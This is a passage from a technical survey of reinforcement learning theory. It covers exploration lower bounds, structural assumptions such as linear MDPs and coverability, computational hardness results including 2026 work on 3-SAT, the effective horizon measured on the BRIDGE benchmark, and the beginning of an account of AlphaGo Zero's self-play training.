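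A wider last layer also has to fit more accurately before the theory gives a useful guarantee. For the password tree, 4,096 units are enough to hide the password with an error of 0.26, and a million units are enough with an error below 0.02. Weisz and colleagues cite a guarantee for agents with a simulator and features that fit every policy's Q-function. With polynomially many queries, such an agent can find a policy that falls short of the best by about √d times the error, where d is the number of units. That shortfall is about 17 for both networks, so the guarantee is uninformative when the return is at most 1. The error would have to be well below 1/√d, which is 0.016 for the smaller network and 0.001 for the larger one.

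These are again worst-case bounds, and the hard tree uses features unrelated to the reward, so the results don't show that a particular network fails on a particular task. A network that plays a video game might develop features that track the position of a key or an enemy, and it could then learn a great deal from a few episodes.

Theorists differ on whether the hard cases are pathological. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, called the exponential bounds known at the time "fairly pathological" and wrote that most real problems have much more structure. Du and colleagues say their bounds are not pathological, because a tree with one hidden reward stays hard under almost any choice of features. Both can be right, since this result leaves open how many real tasks resemble such a tree.

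### Structure in how the environment moves

The main positive results assume something about the environment's dynamics, meaning where actions lead.

In a *linear MDP*, both the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state are weighted sums of the features. In the simplest case, the environment picks one of d dice, each with a face for every state, and rolls it to get the next state. An action's features are the probabilities of picking each die. The agent knows these probabilities but not how the dice are loaded. For any policy the agent follows afterwards, the expected future return of an action is an average of d numbers, one for each die, weighted by the features. The Q-function of every policy is therefore linear in the features, so an agent that works backwards from the last step can represent every function it has to fit.

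*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) analyses an agent that fits the weights by regression and adds a bonus for combinations of features it has rarely seen. Over T steps, its regret is at most of order √(d³H³T), ignoring logarithms, and this bound does not depend on the number of states. The agent therefore needs about d³H⁴/ε² episodes for an average shortfall of ε, so doubling the horizon H multiplies the number of episodes by 16. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Hu and colleagues, 2022) later reduced the regret to the lowest possible order, up to logarithmic factors.

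The regression agent tolerates small departures from linearity only if the sum of the errors in the next-state probabilities is small. Du and colleagues show that keeping each error small is not enough. With 10^15 possible next states, a model can be off by less than 0.001 on every probability and still be completely wrong about where the agent will end up.

Jiang and colleagues introduced *Bellman rank*, which is based on a consistency check. A candidate Q-function predicts the return from step 10 onwards and from step 11 onwards. If it is correct, the first prediction equals, on average, the reward at step 10 plus the second prediction. The average differences between the two sides can be arranged in a table, with a row for every policy that might bring the agent to step 10 and a column for every candidate. The Bellman rank M is the largest rank of such a table at any step. A table's rank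 is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others, so a candidate that passes the check under M suitable policies passes it under all of them.

The algorithm OLIVE follows the candidate that predicts the highest return. If the actual return falls short, OLIVE discards every candidate that fails the check on the new data and repeats. It needs about M²H³A log(N)/ε² episodes, where M is the rank and N is the number of candidates. The rank is at most d in a linear MDP. In an environment where a few hidden states produce a huge variety of observations, it is at most the number of hidden states, provided the value functions depend only on the current observation.

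*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines *coverability*, which is easier to calculate for the examples above. At each step, every state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy under consideration can reach it. The coverability coefficient C is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, taken at the step where that sum is largest. If C is small, one fixed mixture of experience would represent fairly well what every policy encounters.

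In the combination lock with 51 positions, C is at most 102. In the password tree it is 2^50, because for each complete sequence there is a policy that always types it. C is also very large in Wang and colleagues' environment, at least roughly m/6, because the agent can choose any of the m actions and has at least a 1/6 chance of reaching the matching state.

Xie and colleagues prove that GOLF, an existing optimistic algorithm, has regret of about H√(CT log N) over T episodes, even though it isn't given the ideal mixture of experience. Replacing the lock's position number with a camera image would not raise C, as long as no two positions can produce the same image. Adding moving traffic to the background would not raise C either, because the agent's actions don't affect the traffic.

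Realizability means that the answer has a simple form, but it doesn't limit how many different situations an agent might encounter before finding that answer. Linear dynamics, low Bellman rank and low coverability all do, so what the agent learns under some policies carries over to the rest. Wang and colleagues show that either of two extra assumptions makes the number of samples needed in their setting polynomial again, and they note that both implicitly restrict the dynamics.

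### How much of the world has this structure?

Xie and colleagues offer Atari games as an example of rich observations produced by a small hidden machine. The console has only 128 bytes of memory, but that memory can be in 2^1024 different states, most of which never occur in play.

Open-ended tasks look less favourable. In a kitchen with 30 objects, each of which can be in any of ten places, a robot with enough time could bring about any of 10^30 arrangements, so C is at least 10^30. Only things the robot can change count towards C, which includes the objects but not the weather outside. The objects mostly don't affect one another, but C doesn't reflect this useful structure. In writing, each possible ten-token response has a policy that produces it with certainty, so C reaches about 10^47 by the tenth token unless something, such as pretraining, restricts the policies under consideration.

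Even where C is small, the guarantee for GOLF requires *completeness*, which means that if the agent takes any candidate for the next step's Q-function and calculates one step backwards from it, the result must also be among its candidates. Xie and colleagues say it is unclear how to construct such a set for every problem with irrelevant background activity, and they describe their result for those problems as a "luckiness" guarantee. Li points out that adding one function to a complete set can make it incomplete, so a larger network may gain the right Q-function but lose completeness. Mhammedi and colleagues prove that low coverability and a realizable optimal Q-function are enough without completeness if the agent can reset to states it has already visited.

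Li's thesis also examines learners that have a set of candidate policies but no candidate Q-functions. Li constructs a problem in which C is a small constant but every such learner needs exponentially many samples, even with a simulator. For environments with few hidden states, Li obtains a polynomial guarantee by letting the learner reset to visited states and giving it well-spread starting states. An agent that has to act in the world from a fixed start has neither. Li adds that realizability is hard to verify in practice and that even mild violations can sometimes make a guarantee fail.

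Work from 2026 has not closed this gap. In *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026) design an exploration objective that directs an agent towards the state-action pairs it has visited too rarely. They prove that the agent's visits approach the best achievable spread, but only in a finite environment whose transition probabilities the agent already knows.

The case for expecting helpful structure in open-ended tasks therefore rests mainly on Jiang and colleagues' judgement that real problems are easier than the worst case, and on the success of practical systems. Even if structure keeps the number of episodes small, the computation may still be large. The number of episodes OLIVE needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, but its running time grows with the number of candidates itself, and a network with 1,000 two-valued weights can represent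 up to 2^1000 functions.

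## Is exploring computationally harder than predicting?

OLIVE runs slowly because it must repeatedly find the most optimistic candidate that fits all its data. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) cites a proof that, if P ≠ NP as is widely conjectured, no polynomial-time program can carry out OLIVE's steps, even when the environment fits in a small table. Other algorithms solve such small environments quickly, so the proof concerns only OLIVE. But in some larger environments, every algorithm may face a *computational-statistical gap*, where a modest amount of data is enough to determine the answer but computing it is infeasible.

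Suppose the 100-switch panel has a lamp that lights when an odd number of switches in a secret group are on, and a logbook records the lamp at several hundred random settings. If the logbook has no errors, each entry is an equation in 100 unknown bits, and schoolbook elimination solves the equations in about a million steps. If one entry in ten is wrong, three hundred entries still determine the group, because almost certainly no other group agrees with as many of them. But elimination works by adding equations, and the errors accumulate. A sum of two equations is wrong 18% of the time, and a sum of twenty is wrong 49.4% of the time, which is nearly a coin flip. Trying every possible group instead takes 2^100 steps.

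Theorists call this problem *learning parity with noise*. An algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman solves it for n switches in time 2^O(n/log n), according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning. That is faster than trying every group of switches but still much slower than polynomial time.

Such gaps matter most when experience is quick to generate. A fast simulator can produce a million episodes in minutes, so a small bound on the number of episodes needed doesn't guarantee that training will finish in a practical amount of time.

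### Linear features and logical formulas

Learning with linear features has a gap between the samples and the computation it needs. In 2022, Kane, Liu, Lovett and Mahajan studied environments with two actions where only the rewards are random and the optimal Q-function and value function are both exactly linear in the features. The TensorPlan algorithm needs only polynomially many samples in these environments. But Kane and colleagues proved that no algorithm can run in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for thousands of problems that researchers believe are hard. If the rewards are not random either, the problem takes only about d × H steps, where d is the number of features and H is the length of an episode.

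This argument can give at best a *quasi-polynomial* lower bound, which grows like d^(log d). For d = 1,000, that is about 10^30, compared with 10^301 for 2^d. In *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) proved an exponential lower bound for problems with three actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, their bound is exp(min(d, H)^(1/4)), and the best known algorithm takes time exp(min(d, √H)). If the number of features, d, is much larger than the horizon, H, the lower bound rises to nearly exp(√H).

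Both proofs turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a game. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", and the puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. In the 2022 game, the state is a complete assignment of values. On each move, the agent flips one of the variables in the first clause that the assignment violates. At least one of those variables must have a different value in the solution, so the best policy can get closer with every move. The reward comes when the agent reaches a solution or runs out of time.

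The best value of a state depends on its distance from the solution, which is the number of variables set incorrectly. If the solution is 1, 0, 1, the distance of an assignment w is 2 − w₁ + w₂ − w₃. This is a weighted sum of the entries of w, so any polynomial in the distance is a weighted sum of products of those entries. These products can serve as features because computing them doesn't require knowing the solution, which affects only the weights.

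Suppose we had a fast learning algorithm for such games. We could then solve a formula by running the algorithm on a simulation of the game. The moves depend only on the formula, so we can simulate them without knowing the solution. The reward for running out of time depends on the distance to the solution, so we can't compute it, but if it is nearly always zero, we can report zero instead. To earn a good return, the algorithm must reach a solution, which we can then read off the state.

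In the 2022 game, the rewards start to give useful information after quasi-polynomially many plays, which limits the bound. The 2023 game gives a final reward only with exponentially small probability. An exponentially small function is not a low-degree polynomial, so Kane and colleagues divide the game into rounds and multiply one low-degree polynomial per round. They also force the agent to flip variables in every round, since otherwise it could flip nothing, keep a large reward and learn from it.

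### The exponential-time hypothesis is false

The 2023 bound assumes the randomised *exponential-time hypothesis* (ETH), which says that for some constant c > 0, no randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(cn). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* disproved this in October 2026 by giving a deterministic algorithm whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, and OpenAI announced a similar result at the same time.

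The theorem of Kane and colleagues is still valid, but its premise is false, so it no longer rules anything out. A slightly weaker bound can replace it. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) give the new algorithms' running time as 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)), only a little below exponential. They propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis.

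Brunner and colleagues show that if a reduction turns formulas of size s into problems of size about s^b, this hypothesis rules out running times of 2^(N^(1/b − ε)) for problems of size N. Their examples don't include reinforcement learning, but the same arithmetic should apply to the 2023 game, where b is 4. Under the randomised version of the hypothesis, the exponent can be any number below 1/4, such as 0.249, instead of 1/4 itself. The 2022 result that no polynomial-time algorithm exists assumes only NP ≠ RP, which the new algorithms do not contradict.

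They also have no effect on problems of realistic size. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this general type gain nothing on general formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

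Earlier that month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had refuted two other standard hypotheses. It reduced the time for finding three numbers out of n that sum to zero from about n² to n^1.9992, and the time for finding all shortest paths in a network from about n³ to n^2.9995. Those hypotheses concern the exact power of n in a polynomial, so the bounds for linear features don't depend on them. The paper listed general satisfiability among the problems it could not speed up, but ETH was refuted three weeks later. A computational lower bound is no longer proven if its assumption is refuted, whereas the bounds on the number of episodes need no such assumption.

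### Rich observations over a few hidden states

Golowich and colleagues raise a different objection to many hardness results. Under standard assumptions, even supervised learning with neural networks is intractable in the worst case, yet it usually works in practice. So a proof that reinforcement learning is hard because it contains a hard prediction problem explains little about its actual difficulties. Golowich and colleagues instead ask whether reinforcement learning remains hard when prediction is easy.

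Their setting is the *block MDP*, in which a few hidden states produce a huge variety of observations. A camera in a small maze might never take the same picture twice, but each picture shows which of twenty rooms the agent is in. An unknown *decoding function* maps each observation to its hidden state, and the agent knows only a set Φ of candidate functions. The number of episodes needed grows only with log |Φ|, as with OLIVE's candidates, but the running time of the known algorithms grows with |Φ| unless further assumptions are made about Φ.

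The matching prediction problem is a form of regression. The learner gets observations labeled 0 or 1, where the chance of a 1 depends only on the hidden state, and must predict that chance for new observations. For example, the label might record whether the agent later found food. Earlier work showed that learning to earn reward in a block MDP is at least as hard as this regression.

### Why exploration compounds the noise

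The main idea of the proof fits into an environment with two steps, two hidden states (0 and 1) and two actions. The first hidden state b is a fair coin flip. Action 0 keeps the state and action 1 switches it. Each observation has three parts:

- a random string of n bits, like a setting of the switches;
- the parity of that string over a secret group of positions, with noise and the hidden state added;
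- an encrypted copy of the hidden state.

All additions are modulo 2, so adding the same bit twice cancels it. The encrypted copy is there because each observation in a block MDP must determine the hidden state, but the copy is useless to anyone who doesn't know the secret.

Suppose the noise leaves the parity bit correct 51% of the time. In regression, the learner has a label correlated with b. Adding the label to the parity bit cancels b and leaves an ordinary noisy parity problem. If the label matches b 75% of the time, the resulting bit is correct 50.5% of the time.

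To reach state 0 every time, an explorer has to switch exactly when the hidden state is 1, so it must learn to recognise the state. It has no labels, only two observations from the same episode, whose hidden states differ by an action it knows. Adding the two parity bits and the action also cancels b, but because this combines two noisy bits, the result is correct with probability 1/2 + 2δ², or 50.02%. Even with unlimited computing power, the explorer would need about 625 times as many samples as the regression learner, and Golowich and colleagues assume that the running time grows faster still.

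In this small environment, random play already reaches each state half the time. That counts as successful exploration under the usual definition, which only requires a collection of policies that reaches every hidden state as often as possible, up to a polynomial factor. The full proof therefore uses a longer environment in which random play rarely reaches some states. There, the noise in different observations of an episode is correlated, which could reveal the secret. For example, if exactly one of every three parity bits were wrong, a known attack would find the secret in polynomial time. Golowich and colleagues prove that correlation does not make the secret easy to find as long as each noise bit stays close to a fair coin flip given the earlier ones.

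Golowich and colleagues prove that for every constant C, there is a family of block MDPs in which reward-free exploration takes at least (HAS log |Φ|)^C times as long as regression, where S is the number of hidden states. The gap can exceed any chosen polynomial, but the theorem does not show that it is exponential. The theorem also places some limits on how many samples the two algorithms may use. Regression is easy in these families only if its observations come from a distribution that some policy could produce. Golowich and colleagues consider this fair because the data an agent collects would normally meet the condition.

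### How safe is the parity assumption?

The theorem assumes that parity learning is hard at extremely high noise, where each bit is correct with probability 1/2 + δ and δ = 2^(−n/log log n). For n = 65,536, that probability is 1/2 + 2^(−16384). At this noise level, 2^O(n/log log n) samples contain enough information to find the secret, but the best known algorithm takes 2^O(n/log log log n) steps. The assumption is that no algorithm can find the secret in 2^O(n/log log n) steps, even with a polynomial amount of advice prepared in advance for each n.

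Nobody appears to have found a polynomial-time algorithm for parity learning in the wave of results in autumn 2026. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026), from September, still lists this as an open question. In late November, Anthropic released a quantum attack on lattice-based encryption, which relies on a related problem that uses larger numbers instead of bits. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack poses no immediate threat and that three companion papers support the security of this encryption.

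The new 3-SAT algorithms don't obviously help either. A formula that encodes the parity problem directly needs at least one variable for each sample, and at this noise level the number of samples is exponential in n/log log n. Solving such a formula would take far longer than trying all 2^n secrets, though less direct methods might do better.

The main evidence for the assumption is that no one has found a faster algorithm. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey of cryptographic assumptions, describes a proof that parity learning with δ = 1/poly(n) is at least as hard as the worst case of a certain decoding problem. This guarantee is weak because the decoding problem can be solved in quasi-polynomial time, and the proof applies to much lower noise than Golowich and colleagues assume.

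### A perfect predictor may not help

Golowich and colleagues prove a separate result for agents that learn from reward, which the theorem on exploration does not cover. It concerns agents with an *oracle*, an imaginary subroutine that solves every regression problem the agent gives it. Many theoretical algorithms use such oracles in place of a trained neural network. Golowich and colleagues construct block MDPs where the best policy has a short description, but an agent with this oracle needs exponential time unless the oracle's error is exponentially small. The proof assumes that certain ciphers, called pseudorandom permutations, take nearly exponential time to break.

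The agent fails because it has no useful prediction problem to give the oracle. In the two-step environment, it might label each final observation with the action it took and ask the oracle to predict the label. If action 0 led more often to one hidden state and action 1 to the other, the predictor would learn to tell the states apart. But both actions lead to each state half the time, so the labels are pure noise. In the hard block MDPs, every fixed sequence of actions over an episode likewise produces the same distribution of hidden states at each step. The result shows that solving the prediction problem would not be enough to learn from reward. It does not show that learning from reward is harder than prediction, because regression without the oracle is also intractable in these MDPs.

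Stronger oracles are enough. Some algorithms use one that also searches for the most informative labels, and another uses one whose predictor sees two observations from different steps of an episode. Ordinary regression is enough in several special cases:

| Setting | Why regression is enough |
|---|---|
| The agent already has data covering everything any policy could reach | It doesn't need to explore |
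| Episodes have one step | Random actions explore well enough |
| Hidden states change without randomness | Fixed action sequences reach every reachable state, and regression can detect which ones are redundant |
| The best action beats the others by a clear margin | An existing algorithm needs only the regression oracle |

In the first two cases, exploration is not a problem, and in the one-step case learning from reward is computationally equivalent to regression. The third case is more surprising, since there are exponentially many action sequences. The agent can compare two sequences by labelling each observation with the sequence that produced it. If a predictor cannot predict these labels better than chance, the agent needs to keep only one of the sequences. Golowich and colleagues leave open how much randomness an environment can have before this approach fails.

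### When the agent cannot see the full state

In a block MDP, every observation determines the hidden state, even if decoding it takes a lot of computation. In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), an observation may leave several states possible, which can remove the advantage of having few states. For example, if the 51-position combination lock stops displaying its position, it becomes as hard as the password tree.

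Planning is hard even when the agent knows all the rules. The best action may depend on everything the agent has seen and done, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon POMDP planning is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as 3-SAT and probably harder.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi showed in 2022 that planning becomes much easier if the observations are always somewhat informative. Their condition, *observability*, requires that two clearly different beliefs about the hidden state lead to clearly different predictions of the next observation. Suppose the lock's display shows the true position 60% of the time and a random position otherwise. The predicted displays for two beliefs then differ by 60% as much as the beliefs themselves. Old observations soon lose their importance, so the agent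 can act almost optimally by remembering only recent steps, and the number of steps it needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. The running time is therefore quasi-polynomial, but it can still be long, because with two actions and 51 possible displays there are about 10^20 different ten-step histories.

Kane and colleagues cite algorithms that learn and plan in observable POMDPs in quasi-polynomial time. The guarantee weakens as the observations become less informative. Golowich and colleagues cite proofs that learning is computationally hard if observability can shrink polynomially as the problem grows. Those proofs also assume versions of the exponential-time hypothesis, so they now need a weaker assumption such as the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

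## Why does deep reinforcement learning work at all if the worst case is exponential?

*Deep reinforcement learning* uses neural networks to represent policies or value functions. It solves many problems that these lower bounds might suggest are hopeless, even though two of its standard algorithms explore almost at random. DQN is Q-learning with a network in place of the table, and it explores by ε-greedy. PPO trains a network that gives each action a probability. It samples actions from those probabilities and makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than expected. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), deep reinforcement learning still relies on such heuristics because the exploration methods for small tables do not carry over directly to large state spaces.

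In the Atari game Freeway, an agent choosing among three actions has 3^50 possible action sequences in the first 50 steps. The worst-case bound for deterministic environments is about 10^25 steps, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that PPO and DQN each need fewer than 1.5 million. They explain such results with the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how many steps ahead an agent must search exhaustively, before switching to random play, to identify the best next action.

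### Judging actions by random play

The definition uses a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), which works in environments without randomness. GORP has two settings, a lookahead depth k and a number of repetitions m. It chooses one action at a time:

1. It replays the actions it has already chosen.
2. It tries every possible sequence of k further actions and then plays at random until the episode ends. It does this m times for each sequence.
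3. It averages the returns for each sequence.
4. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step.

Each random continuation is a *rollout*. GORP chooses H actions, and for each one it tests A^k sequences with m rollouts of H steps, so it takes H² × A^k × m steps in total. Laidlaw and colleagues combine the search depth k and the number of rollouts m into one number, h = k + log_A(m), which makes the total H² × A^h. The effective horizon is the smallest h that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With two actions, doubling the number of rollouts adds as many steps as looking one action further ahead.

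Suppose the program with the 50-key password gives a score after the last keystroke. How hard the password is to find depends on what the score measures.

| Score | Rollouts per choice | Effective horizon | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct keys before the first mistake | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Correct keys in any position | About 75 | About 7 | About 7,500 |
| 1 if every key is correct, otherwise 0 | Hundreds of trillions | About 50 | Over 10^16 |

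With the first score, a wrong first key always gives 0 and the right one gives at least 1, so one rollout of each is enough to tell them apart. With the second, the right key adds one point, but luck on the other keys changes the score by several points, so GORP has to average over many rollouts. With the third, random play almost never earns anything. All three scores arrive at the end of the episode, so the delay alone does not make the problem hard.

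More rollouts do not help if random play makes the worse action look better. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.75 or enter a passage where two further correct choices earn 1. Random play in the passage earns 0.25 on average, so GORP with one-step lookahead takes the 0.75 however many rollouts it uses. It finds the better option only when it looks ahead three steps (k = 3).

Bounds based on the effective horizon have a smaller exponent, but they are still exponential. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs on the order of H²A^h/h steps on some problem with effective horizon h. They also prove related upper bounds for two variants of GORP that work more like PPO and DQN, as part of their argument that the effective horizon applies beyond GORP.

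### What 155 benchmark environments show

To compare the theory with practice, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic environments. It has 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of games with automatically generated levels) and 33 MiniGrid mazes with features such as keys and doors. They used a program to list every reachable state in each environment, sometimes tens of millions, so that they could calculate the values of random play exactly.

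In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest value under random play. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The figure of 104 is less surprising given that it includes all 33 MiniGrid mazes, where the only reward is for reaching a goal. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that every environment of this kind has the property, because random play has some chance of success after exactly those actions that leave the goal within reach. Among the Atari and Procgen environments, 71 of 122 have the property. The all-or-nothing password has it too, but the differences in value between actions are far too small to measure. A 15-step version of *Montezuma's Revenge* needs only one step of lookahead, but with 18 actions and an effective horizon estimated at 8.2, GORP could need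 about four trillion steps.

The effective horizon takes this into account, and it predicts training times well. Its rank correlation with the number of steps PPO needed was 0.81, compared with 0.26 for the R-max bound, which multiplies the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The correlation between PPO's and DQN's training times was 0.77. In 86% of cases, the effective horizon also correctly predicted whether each algorithm would succeed at all. Always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN.

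Because the effective horizon depends on the reward, it can also be used to predict how shaping will change training time. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the mazes, with bonuses for approaching the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. Predicted and actual changes in training time had a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, which is modest support. For DQN, a simpler measure that ignores everything after the lookahead reached 0.70, and for both algorithms a forecast of no change would typically have been closer to the actual result. The comparison also leaves out mazes that an algorithm solved only with shaping, where shaping matters most.

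A pretrained starting policy changes the effective horizon because it replaces the random policy in the rollouts. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in 82 environments, using policies trained on recordings of people playing Atari or on other Procgen levels. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted how PPO's training time changed. The only other bound they tested that depends on the starting policy was very inaccurate.

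### Environments with randomness

GORP memorises a list of actions, which fails if the same actions can lead to different states. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces SQIRL, an algorithm that replaces the list with a neural network. SQIRL follows the policy it has learned for the earlier steps and then plays at random. It trains the network to predict the return of random play from each state and action. If k is greater than 1, it improves these predictions with k − 1 rounds of Q-learning-style updates. It then fixes its policy for the current step and moves on to the next.

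SQIRL separates exploration from learning. The network only has to solve ordinary prediction problems, and the returns from random play provide the labels that an agent lacks in the hardest block MDPs. The proof assumes that the network predicts well on new data from the same distribution, which neural networks usually do in practice. Under this assumption, the number of steps SQIRL needs is exponential only in a version of the effective horizon for stochastic environments.

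Laidlaw and colleagues modified 155 environments so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. PPO solved 96 of them, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. SQIRL had an advantage because the researchers searched for the best k and m in each environment. They present it as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning, not as a practical competitor.

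### When is ε-greedy exploration enough?

Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, approach the puzzle from the agent's current policy. An ε-greedy agent mostly sees what happens close to that policy, so it improves quickly only if a better policy is nearby. In a small environment, they measure this with the *myopic exploration gap*:

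α = (improvement in return) / √c

The number c measures how much more often the current policy or the better one visits any state-action pair than the exploring agent does. If several policies are better, α is the largest ratio any of them gives. The number of episodes an agent spends on poor policies grows like 1/α², and Dann and colleagues prove a lower bound that nearly matches.

In one of their examples, an agent needs 13 correct moves to cross a grid. With four possible moves and ε = 0.1, 1/α² is about 3 × 10^21 if only the goal gives a reward. Small rewards every three steps along the route reduce it to at most about 40 million, because the agent then only has to find three moves at a time. Small rewards that lead the agent away from the goal, as the diver's penalties do, leave it as badly off as having no small rewards.

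Laidlaw and colleagues object that α can be tiny in an easy problem. Their example has two routes with total rewards of H and H − 1, and choosing the larger immediate reward leads to the better route. The analysis by Dann and colleagues cannot rule out that the agent at some point settles on the worse route, where it would have to change every action to improve, so the resulting bound is exponential. Laidlaw and colleagues also found no easy way to calculate α for an arbitrary environment and left it out of their experiments on BRIDGE.

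The two measures also seem to give conflicting results about shaping. Dann and colleagues show that α does not change if the bonuses cancel out over every episode. But the bonuses in the shaped MiniGrid mazes do not cancel out, because an agent that finishes closer to the goal keeps part of its bonus.

### Did people choose easy benchmarks?

Effective horizons might be low in BRIDGE because people pick tasks where random play earns something. Arcade games, for example, usually let beginners score points early. Some choices in building BRIDGE also favor low effective horizons. Laidlaw and colleagues excluded environments where every action sequence earns the same total reward, and they set the length of *Montezuma's Revenge* at 15 steps because 10 gave no chance of a reward and 20 produced too many states. In most of the Atari games, each action lasts half a second, so random play gets further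 than it would if it changed direction every frame.

But BRIDGE also contains hard problems. PPO failed in 60 of the environments, and one 100-step Procgen maze has an estimated effective horizon of 40. Selection may explain why so many benchmarks are easy, but it does not explain which ones are easy, whereas the effective horizon explains that fairly well. Researchers would need a sample of tasks that nobody had chosen for being learnable to find out how common low effective horizons are elsewhere.

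The short episodes are a more serious limitation. Laidlaw and colleagues cut episodes off at between 10 and 200 steps to keep the number of states manageable. Their estimates for three Atari games rise steeply as the episodes get longer:

| Steps per episode | Freeway | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.4 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 8.1 | 19.6 | 17.3 |
| 70 | 9.1 | 28.1 | 48.5 |
| 100 | 55.4 | 70.1 | 87.0 |

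A hundred steps is only 50 seconds of play. The figures are upper bounds and do not always rise (Freeway's is 30.3 at 200 steps). Part of the increase may also come from requiring an exactly optimal policy. Still, they give little reason to expect the effective horizon to stay small in long tasks.

Deep reinforcement learning can do better than the effective horizon predicts. In 30-step Pong, the measure implies about five billion training steps. GORP took over 80 million, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the networks learn once how to hit the ball and reuse the skill in later rounds, whereas GORP learns every step separately.

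Full-length games have too many states to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues could only compare scores on them. In deterministic versions of seven Atari games lasting up to 27,000 steps, GORP outscored both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three more. SQIRL outscored both in three of six games and scored lower than both in two. Learning from random play can evidently produce good scores in long games, but these results do not show that it finds optimal policies.

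*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) later supported the idea on a much smaller scale. It considers policies that choose the actions which tend to precede success in a model of past behaviour. Such a policy can go wrong because it evaluates each action as if the old policy would choose the later ones, when it will choose them itself. In 140 randomly chosen MDPs with 4 to 122 states, this mismatch tended to increase with the estimated effective horizon. The result fits the theory but does not test it on deep reinforcement learning benchmarks.

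### Long tasks with one final reward

Many practical tasks, like the mazes, take many steps and either succeed or fail. For such tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that GORP needs at most about HA × ln(2H)/p episodes, where p is the smallest chance that random play reaches the goal after an action that leaves it within reach. GORP can therefore learn a long task in a manageable number of episodes if random play often succeeds, for instance because mistakes are easy to undo.

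In MiniGrid, p falls quickly as the number of stages in the task grows. For a maze with two small rooms, the estimated effective horizon is 2.4, so GORP would need about 740,000 steps. With six rooms, the estimate rises to 24.8, and GORP would need about 2 × 10^23 steps. The six-room maze has about 11,200 states, so R-max would need at most 7 million steps. As in the combination lock, directed exploration removes the difficulty, but only because there are few enough states to list.

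If a task has 20 stages and the agent has one try at each, with a 0.1 probability of passing, it succeeds once in 10^20 attempts on average. With a probability of 0.5 per stage, it succeeds about once in a million. The bound for GORP holds for any starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so starting from a policy that already passes each stage half the time would reduce the number of attempts needed by a factor of about 10^14 without any change to the reward.

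## What has been achieved with reward alone?

A learner with random weights does not start with a policy that passes each stage half the time. In a two-player game, it can get a similar success rate through *self-play*, which means playing against a copy of itself, because one of the two copies usually wins. DeepMind's programs for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), the best-known successes of training without human data, depend on self-play.

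### Go, chess and shogi

Silver and Hassabis explain in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) that early versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals. They then improved by reinforcement learning, and one of them beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

AlphaGo Zero skips the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that starts with random weights and plays both sides of every game. The network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

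1. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations of the game. It follows moves that the network rates highly and adds a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
2. It plays one of the moves that it visited most often in these simulations.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, who gets a reward of 1. The loser gets −1.
4. The network learns to predict the winner from each position and to match the move probabilities that came out of the search.

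The bonus in the first step is a form of optimism about the unknown, as in R-max. The search also helps with credit assignment, because it provides better move probabilities as a training target for the network at every position, in addition to the final result. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

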